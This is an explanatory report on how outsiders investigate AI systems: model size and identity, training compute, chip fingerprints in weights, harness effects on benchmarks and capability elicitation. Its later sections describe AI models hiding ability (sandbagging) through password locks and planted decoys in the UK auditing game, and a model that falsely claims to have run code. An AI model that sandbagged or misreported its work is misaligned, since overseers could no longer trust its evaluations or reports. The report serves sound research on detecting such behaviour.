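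Among closed models, Nikolić found lower bounds of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 111 billion for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. He did not test GPT-5.5. The repeated 111 billion figure is the size of the largest open model that each GPT model beat, so the two may still differ in size. No open model in the comparison was larger than 405 billion parameters, so this part of the test could not give a higher bound.

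None of these bounds contradicts Li's estimates, which are all higher, but the two methods rank the models differently. Before halving, Nikolić's curve gives 563 billion parameters for Sonnet 4.6 and 122 billion for GPT-4.1, while Li estimates about 766 billion and about 2.2 trillion. Both methods measure what a model has memorised, so at least one of them must be affected by something other than size, such as differences in training data or in how readily the models answer.

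### Hunter Alpha

Finding out who made the model behind an API can be fairly easy if the investigator has a list of candidates. Li cites LLMmap, a method that compares a model's answers with those of known models and identified the right one among 42 versions more than 95% of the time. Li also cites Gao and colleagues, who found that 11 of 31 APIs offering Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights. But such comparisons can't identify a model that nobody has seen before.

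On 11 March 2026 a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared without a developer's name on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Many people suspected it was V4, the next model expected from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi’s*, Hunter Alpha described itself as a Chinese model and said its training data ended in May 2025, the same date DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Its profile listed 1 trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text it could handle at once) of a million tokens, both similar to what Chinese media expected of V4. TVN24's *Potężny model wywołał poruszenie. Twórca ujawnia kulisy projektu* reports that the engineer Daniel Dewhurst considered its reasoning style the strongest clue, because style is hard to hide and usually reflects how a developer trained the model.

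A week after Hunter Alpha appeared, the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi announced that the model was an early test version of its MiMo-V2-Pro.

The clues were weaker evidence for DeepSeek than they had seemed. Several Chinese companies were building large models, and more than one could have chosen the same training cut-off date. The size and context window matched press reports about V4, but nobody outside DeepSeek could compare Hunter Alpha with V4. The chatbot's statements about itself added little, because a developer can put such details into a model's instructions. The reasoning style could have come from Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's model team and may have brought similar training methods from DeepSeek, where she used to work.

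Some evidence pointed away from DeepSeek. Before Xiaomi's announcement, Umur Ozkul, who runs independent AI tests, had concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4. TVN24 reports that he based this on Hunter Alpha's architecture and how it handled tokens. Nikolić's later results would have supported his conclusion. The released MiMo-V2-Pro had memorized famous texts much less well than DeepSeek V3.1, despite being larger, and a new DeepSeek model would probably not have been so much worse at this than the old one. This would have been only a moderate clue, since DeepSeek could have changed its training data.

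How a model divides text into tokens is often a better clue than its style. Companies use different programs, called tokenizers, to divide text, and many APIs report how many tokens each request used. An investigator can send unusual strings of characters and compare the counts with those from published tokenizers. A mismatch is evidence against a suspected developer, but a company can change its tokenizer between models. A match is also inconclusive, because anyone can reuse a published tokenizer.

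In August 2026 developers used this kind of evidence on Ox Alpha, another anonymous model on OpenRouter. According to 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), a Chinese article on anonymous releases, they noticed that the model's tokenizer, error messages and some of its habits resembled those of the GLM-5 models made by the Chinese company Zhipu. Zhipu was a reasonable guess, since it had already tested GLM-5 on OpenRouter under the name Pony Alpha, but it had not claimed Ox Alpha when the article appeared on 24 August.

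## From computing power to what a system can do

Once investigators know roughly how many chips a developer has, from satellite images or sales records, they can calculate how much training those chips could have done. Inferring how capable the developer's models are is much less reliable, because developers can get very different results from the same amount of computing.

### Estimating training compute

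Investigators can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the training run, the same formula used in compute accounting.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

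Outsiders can rarely observe how long a training run lasted, and the developer may have divided its chips among several jobs. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. The rest goes to experiments, smaller trial versions and post-training, the further training that follows a model's long initial run through trillions of tokens (pre-training). An investigator who assumed that all the chips spent the whole period on one run could overestimate that run's compute fivefold.

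A second formula starts from the model instead of the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. In a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters active for a given token.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, gives the necessary figures, as does *LongCat-2.0*, a model description from Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, has not disclosed how many tokens it used to train Kimi K3, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham use LongCat-2.0's token count instead.

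| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat-2.0 | about 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

Using total parameters by mistake would raise the estimate for LongCat, which has 1.6 trillion, 33-fold. Even with the correct parameter count, the formula leaves out some of the computation, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, and all of the post-training.

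The two formulas share no inputs, so each is a useful check on the other. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* combines them to estimate how many chips a developer needed. For DeepSeek-V3, the result was 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek had disclosed 2,048. The match is encouraging, but it is a single case, and DeepSeek had published the model's size and training data. For a closed model, an investigator would have to estimate the number of parameters, which can make the result several times too high or too low.

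### How errors build up

The terms are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. Suppose the number of chips could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, utilisation by 1.5 and training time by 2. If all three errors go the same way, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 × 1.5 × 2 = 4.2.

Independent errors will usually cancel out to some extent. To combine them, the investigator takes the logarithm of each factor, squares it, adds the squares, takes the square root and converts the result back:

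exp(√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 2.4

For the run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, a factor of 2.4 gives a range of 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 7.4 × 10²⁶, while a factor of 4.2 gives 0.7 × 10²⁶ to 13 × 10²⁶. The difference could matter legally. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and only the first range is entirely above that threshold.

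Errors are often related. For example, an investigator who takes both the number of chips and the training time from a company's press release may overestimate both if the company exaggerated them.

In this calculation, learning the exact training time would lower the combined uncertainty factor from 2.4 to 1.7, while learning the exact number of chips would lower it only to 2.2. A former employee who remembers how long the run lasted may therefore be more useful than a sharper satellite image.

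### Predicting a benchmark score

To predict a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, researchers plot the scores of models whose training compute is known against the logarithm of that compute. They usually fit an S-shaped curve, because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose models trained with 10²⁵ operations score 30%, and those trained with 10²⁶ score 50%. A logistic curve, a common S-shape, then predicts 70% at 10²⁷ and 84% at 10²⁸. Near the middle of this curve, a compute estimate that is wrong by a factor of 2.4 shifts the predicted score by about eight percentage points.

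The curve itself can also be wrong. In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI tested such predictions on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. When he extrapolated to models with ten times as much compute, the average error was about 6 percentage points for the overall score on a set of hard tasks and 18 points for individual tasks.

An investigator usually wants to know about a particular capability, such as finding flaws in software, so the larger error is more relevant. Owen's study also came out before developers began selling models that reason at length before answering, and training compute is probably a poorer guide to what those models can do.

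### Getting more from less compute

Better architectures, data and training methods let developers reach the same result with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Estimates of how much it reduces the compute needed each year range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, but they measure different things. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to predict standard texts equally well halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year.

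The figure of 60 comes from a rough analysis by Aaron Scher in 2025. He looked at how quickly the compute needed for a given level of general capability falls after one developer has reached it. Developers who are catching up can copy the leader's methods and train on its model's answers, so the figure can include gains from this copying as well as from better algorithms.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress greatly changes the estimate of how much hardware a capability requires. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If progress cuts that requirement threefold a year, then after two years a developer would need about 11,000 H100s running for a month at 40% utilisation to reproduce it. If progress cuts it sixtyfold a year, 27 H100s would be enough. The faster rate probably could not continue that long for any one capability, but even the slower one soon makes a fixed compute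 threshold out of date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of checking compliance.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or judgements of another, also weakens the link between computing power and capability. The new model can acquire abilities that took far more compute to develop the first time, and an estimate of its training compute leaves out the compute used to train the earlier model. In its V4 project, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used distillation to combine their abilities in one model. US officials have also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling American companies' models.

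Post-training can make up for a smaller pre-training run. At the end of July 2026, DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash with the same size and architecture as the April preview. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, the gains came from additional post-training, and DeepSeek said the model now substantially outperformed the V4-Pro preview on several agent and coding benchmarks. V4-Pro's pre-training had taken nearly four times as much compute. DeepSeek reported these results itself, but they show how an estimate based on pre-training compute could rank two models in the wrong order.

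Owners can also improve a model's results by running it with more compute, for example by letting it reason for longer. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a larger thinking budget, V4-Flash did about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, though it still did worse on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. This requires no training, so an auditor looking for training on the owner's chips would not detect it.

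OpenAI's GPT-5 is probably the best-known example of a better model trained with less compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, because OpenAI had shifted its effort towards post-training. OpenAI has not published either figure, so this conclusion is an inference. But GPT-5 was clearly better at reasoning and coding, so ranking the two models by training compute would probably have put the weaker one first.

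### What too few chips can rule out

Using hardware to set a limit on training is safer than using it to infer a capability. Suppose a developer had only 5,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, they could have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Even at 100%, which is impossible, the total would be 3.8 × 10²⁵, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. The developer therefore can't have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips in that time.

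Compute accounting can use the same kind of limit if the auditor shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. The auditor would have to add up all the chips available to the developer, including rented ones.

The limit also applies only to training. A company with a single server can run a capable model that somebody else trained, if the weights are public and fit in the server's memory. Having plenty of chips also doesn't prove that a company trained anything.

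Inferring a developer's hardware from its model's capabilities is riskier than inferring capabilities from hardware. The claim that a model is too good for the chips its developer admits to having holds only if the developer had no more efficient way to train it. People arguing about which chips Chinese developers use have therefore relied mostly on other evidence.

### The chips behind DeepSeek-V4

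Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. These were then Nvidia's most advanced, and the United States barred their export to China. The sources said that data centres in other countries installed the chips, dismantled them after an inspection and shipped them to China. Nvidia called the claims "far-fetched" (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*).

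In February 2026 a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which were probably in Inner Mongolia. According to Deccan Herald's *China’s DeepSeek Trains AI on Nvidia Blackwell Chip Despite US Export Ban*, the official would not say how the government knew. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

When DeepSeek released its V4 preview in April, it emphasised that it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. This could have been post-training, which is easier to do on Huawei hardware than pre-training because much of it consists of generating and scoring answers. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training V4 models on an Ascend system. DeepSeek's technical report describes testing a method for speeding up the model on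 both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the gains it reports are for running the model, not pre-training it.

The amount of compute does not rule out that DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on Huawei chips. In a leaked transcript from July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one GB300, a Blackwell model, trains as fast as eight to ten of Huawei's Ascends, so the allocation would match 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. By these figures, DeepSeek's Huawei chips could have pre-trained it in roughly three or four months. Huawei could have supplied that many chips, since Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascends in 2025.

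According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026. If so, DeepSeek probably did not have enough suitable Huawei chips when it pre-trained V4, which it released in April.

### A fingerprint in the weights

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, published technical evidence from the models. Before training a model, the developer fills its weights with random-looking numbers from a generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. A GPU's many processor cores generate these numbers at once, so the number of cores partly determines which weight each number ends up in. Training changes most of these numbers but leaves some almost intact.

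DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and hardware layouts for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers. DeepSeek-V3 matched Hopper, the older Nvidia generation that includes the H100. V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, the number in Nvidia's B200 and B300, and V4-Pro matched one with 152, the number in the GB200 and GB300. All four chips belong to the newer Blackwell generation. Models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group showed the same change from Hopper to Blackwell.

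A search this large will produce some strong matches by chance. DePue calculated that the best chance match should be about 8 standard deviations from the average, but the strongest match for each of the six Blackwell models was between 49 and 1,385, so coincidence is not a serious explanation. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, adds that a physical B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of weights tested from V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly. An H100 could not reproduce them.

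The fingerprint identifies the chip that created the initial weights, but a developer could then have moved the model to other hardware for training. This seems uncommon. DePue found 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the fingerprint matched the disclosure every time. Still, a method that was wrong 10% of the time would have about an 8% chance of getting 24 right in a row. Unemployment Labs writes that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" the conclusion that DeepSeek and the others trained on Blackwells.

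The fingerprint also can't show where the chips were or how the companies got access to them, since it would be the same whether a company had smuggled the chips or rented them. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and used others in Thailand. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) cites an assessment by Tom's Hardware that Chinese companies can currently rent Blackwells abroad legally.

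Outside checks were still limited in mid-November. Soha reports that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had verified the results, but they were unnamed and worked for DeepSeek's competitors. DePue had published the code, but no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and the public files did not include V4-Pro. The Vanguard found no comment from the companies in the sources it reviewed.

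The estimates of how many chips the companies used are much less reliable than the fingerprints. The estimate for V4-Pro ranges from 750 to 6,000 chips. In the 12 November version, the best estimates for the five training runs add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, but Barik, writing a few days later, gives a total of about 12,000. According to The Vanguard, the researchers said they were not confident in these numbers.

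DeepSeek probably pre-trained V4 on Blackwells. The fingerprint is the best evidence because it does not depend on what anonymous sources or officials said. Liang's remark about delivery dates also makes Huawei chips less likely. The earlier press report and the US official's statement add less, since both may have come from the same intelligence. The public evidence does not show whether DeepSeek broke export law.

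### Meituan's claim about Chinese chips

Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of closely connected AI chips. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports the company's claim that it used more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators and no Nvidia hardware.

Meituan did not name the chip but disclosed that it had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham used this to rule out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 GB, and its newer 950 series, which has at least 112 GB. The older 910B, with 64 GB, would fit, as would a similar chip from another Chinese company.

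They then checked whether 50,000 chips of this kind could have done the work. They assumed 30% utilisation, the figure Huawei had reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends, and allowed for time lost to failures and restarts. The training would have taken about 1.7 million chip-days, or just over a month on 50,000 chips. Meituan reported only "millions of accelerator-days".

This makes Meituan's claim plausible but doesn't confirm it. About 5,900 H100s at 40% utilisation could have done the same amount of computing in 50 days. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or what utilisation it achieved, so outsiders cannot compare the estimate with the actual run.

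Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the weights that Meituan released, although it did find one in the newest models it could read from several other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. The missing fingerprint is some independent evidence that Meituan did not secretly use Nvidia chips, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the method finds a fingerprint in models trained on them. The 24 correct results do not establish that rate if DePue counted only models in which he had found a readable fingerprint.

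## Designing tests for a suspected capability

Chips, code and documents can suggest that a system has a capability, but the most direct evidence comes from getting the system to use it. An investigator has to use these clues to design a test whose result depends on whether the capability exists.

### From a clue to a test

Suppose a company sells a customer service chatbot whose documented purpose is answering questions from the product manual. An auditor reading the software inventory finds a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model write and run programs. Before sending any requests, the auditor writes down four things:

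- the function: the chatbot can run code
- the expected result if it can: given 40 random letters, it returns their correct SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code that a program computes instantly
- the expected result if it can't: it refuses or returns a wrong code
- a comparison system known to lack the function: the same model, used through its developer's API with no tools connected

The letters have to be random so that the model can't have seen the answer in training, and the code is too long to guess. The auditor still needs the comparison system, because a model that reasons at length could conceivably do the calculation step by step. If the comparison system also returns correct codes, the auditor can't tell from this test whether the chatbot ran a program or reasoned its way to the answer. If only the chatbot succeeds, it can almost certainly run programs. Finding out whether those programs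 can reach the internet or the customer database requires a separate test.

If testers write down in advance what result they expect if the system has the capability and what they expect if it doesn't, they will find it harder to treat any outcome as confirmation. The CIA made that mistake when it treated Iraq's denial that its tubes were for centrifuges as evidence that they were.

If the chatbot failed to run code, the result would be harder to interpret, because the company may have disconnected the interpreter or told the chatbot not to use it for customers. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of capability. Contextual capabilities are what a system could do now, with the tools and connections it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with anything it can get for itself, for example by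 browsing to a website that runs code. Absolute capabilities are what it could do with any tools and connections. A chatbot with a disconnected interpreter may be able to run code only in the absolute sense, so the auditor should say which kind of capability the test covers. Sharkey and colleagues also recommend an audit whenever a developer plans to give a system new tools or connections.

### Changing one component at a time

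An investigator can measure how much a component contributes to a capability by running the same tasks with and without it, keeping everything else the same. A component's effect can be very large, as it was for OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

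ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests from September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same basic interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and replaces long conversations with summaries, a process called compaction.

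Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, so a fair comparison has to go row by row.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

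Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. An auditor using only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what customers could do with the same model and OpenAI's ordinary settings. ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

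The table does not show which feature of the Provider Adapter made the difference, because the harness adds both at once. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier test with the same limitation. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with both features switched on. OpenAI says the official harness lowered the score by discarding the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and by dropping the oldest messages once the record grew too long. This is plausible, although OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending its own settings.

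Separating the effects of the two features would take four runs: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. Removing only one feature can be misleading, because if either were enough by itself, the result would not change and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the removed feature was useless.

A more common mistake is changing the model and the harness together. After Astra's release, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that the site had published the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with Sol's 7.8%.

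Even a planned experiment can accidentally change more than the variable being tested. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three harnesses on tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if attempts that hit a software fault count as failures. But the simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the harness. On the harder tasks, that was true of GPT-5.5, whose accuracy varied by only 6 points, but not of Opus.

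### Bringing out a model's best performance

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or extra training to bring out a model's best performance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) explains that elicitation is necessary because a model can possess a capability without exhibiting it. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well across typical requests. It possesses the capability if it does the task well with at least one reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

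The tests that testers can try depend on their access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds grey-box access between the two levels described earlier.

| Access | What testers have | What they can try |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | requests and answers | better prompts, worked examples, repeated attempts, a different harness |
| Grey-box | also token probabilities, some internal states, or a service for training the model on their own examples | further training without holding the weights |
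| White-box | also the weights and all internal states | any kind of training, and searching or altering the model's internal states |

Prompting is the method that requires the fewest resources. It works better if testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before answering, which can help them tell a refusal from an inability.

Tools and harnesses can add much more, but it may be unclear whose ability the test measures. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems built harnesses for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. All 72 runs scored higher than the small model did without a harness, by 0.275 on average. But the builder had done much of the reasoning in advance, which makes the harness rather like the dictionary in the prompt. The gain is good evidence of what the finished system can do, but weaker evidence that the small model already had the ability. An auditor assessing a product needs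 the finished system's score.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task done well) is usually the strongest method for revealing a suspected capability. It can also teach the model something new, so testers use as few examples as possible, test the model on questions that differ from those examples, and give a comparison model the same training.

Test results depend heavily on how a capability is elicited, so *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is only a claim about a test configuration. An audit should therefore record the prompts, tools, harness, reasoning effort, number of attempts and any training behind each score.

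### Experiments with planted abilities

Nobody knows the true limits of an ordinary model, so testers cannot tell how often their methods miss a capability. Researchers address this by planting a hidden ability in a model and seeing whether others can find it. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. Testing a model with the password shows its true level of ability, and testers who don't have the password try to reach that level.

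Fine-tuning was effective at recovering hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one recognisable group of problems also recovered the ability on other groups.

Testers recovered less of a model's ability when their demonstrations were often wrong, however many they used. If they had only poor demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, they could still recover most of the ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, provided the demonstrations were not too poor. This reliance on demonstrations would be a serious limitation when testing a model that was better at a task than any human expert, because nobody could write a good demonstration.

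These experiments tested whether researchers could recover an ability they knew was there. An auditor usually has the harder job of deciding whether a model has a hidden ability at all, without wrongly flagging models that have none.

### The UK auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three hid none, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to cause false alarms. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were hiding ability, and on which tasks.

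The blue team had the weights of all five models and a trusted, ordinary Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. In the first phase it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal states. In the second it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The percentages in the table are the blue team's confidence that each model was hiding something.

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
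|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | hid ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | hid ability on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than tossing a coin. It may have exaggerated its confidence, because to win it had to report at least 90% confidence that a model was hiding ability if it was, and at most 50% if it was honest. But it also made real mistakes, such as recommending Cedar after the first phase as the only model fit to deploy. Its one correct answer in that phase, Oak, was partly luck. It was 75% confident that Oak was hiding ability on the hacking tasks, but 92% confident about reasoning tasks on which Oak was hiding nothing.

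Yew was a copy of the trusted comparison model, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious. Investigators run this risk whenever they start a test with expectations based on a system's parts.

Each method had its own problems:

- **Reading transcripts.** The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, which closely resembled those of a weaker model. An AI tool for analysing transcripts accused the honest Baobab, partly because its score of 49.9% seemed too close to half.
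- **Prompting.** The blue team tried many prompts, including Bible verses, in the hope that only dishonest models would improve by a lot. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did.
- **Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal states, in this case one associated with dishonest statements. Probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but double negatives also set them off, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.
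- **Training on one correct demonstration.** This method exposed Cedar, whose scores rose most on the tasks where it had been hiding the most ability. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

Even the last method raised the scores of some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 on some reasoning tasks. Training took most models to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. Oak's gain was also much larger than the 13 points its password unlocked, so most of it did not come from the planted ability.

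A higher score after training therefore shows that a model can reach that level, but not that it was hiding anything. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to determine whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on examples of the test task to remove any sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it. The examples have to come from the task being tested. Training Oak on reasoning or coding tasks did not reveal what it could do on the hacking tasks.

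The game is too small to give a reliable error rate, since it involved one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice round. In the practice round, where the honest models had no distracting habits, the blue team caught one of the two dishonest models and raised no false alarms. *AuditBench* (2026) also reports a better result from an earlier contest, in which three of four teams found an objective that researchers had planted in a model, but that contest had no honest decoys.

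Planted abilities may also differ from real sandbagging. A model that had to reason in writing about when to underperform would probably be easier to catch than Cedar. But a model with goals of its own might resist training in ways that a password-locked model does not. The promising methods also need more access than outside testers often get, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*.

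### Detection methods from 2026

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging does not work well. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. The answers from Meta's ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely indicated sandbagging on three questions, and those from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on six.

The pattern of a model's right and wrong answers is more useful. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, borrow a method from human testing that gives each model a level θ and each question a difficulty *b* and a sharpness *a*:

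probability of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

With *a* = 1, a model has an 88% chance of passing a question two units below its level and a 12% chance of passing a question two units above it. It should fail the easier question and pass the harder one only about 1.4% of the time. One such pair of results means little, but many suggest the model is not answering normally.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated these values from the answers of up to 192 models, and set the threshold so that the test would flag 10% of ordinary models by mistake. The test caught at least 80% of cases in which a prompt told a model to change its behaviour on only some questions. A change on every question is harder to detect this way, because the answers then look like those of a model at a different level. Comparing the model with its own earlier results may reveal the change. The models were answering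 safety tests, and the prompted ones were unusually cautious, so the results are only indirect evidence about hidden abilities.

Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss look for test scores below chance. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and has about a one in 7,000 chance of getting ten or fewer. A score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models told to underperform, and found that they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama 3 8B chose options E and F for 58% of its answers. Such a preference could be a warning sign, but a more capable model might imitate a normal spread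 of answers.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for a suspected behaviour with a training method that may reduce false alarms. They train a model on examples of the behaviour but let only a small random share of its adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it more easily than one that doesn't. To measure this, they divide the score after limited training by the score after full training.

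Kane and colleagues tested the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the adjustable weights free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to provoke. This design is useful when an auditor has no comparison model, because behaviours the model is believed to lack can serve as the comparison. But they studied tendencies rather than abilities, and have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor also has to suspect a particular behaviour before training on examples of it.

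### What passes and failures establish

A pass can prove that a system has a capability once the investigator has ruled out other explanations. The model may have memorised the answer, the prompt or harness may have supplied it, or the scoring may be faulty. New questions and a comparison system rule out most of these. One genuine pass shows that the system can do the task, but gives a poor estimate of how often it will succeed. After one success in 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

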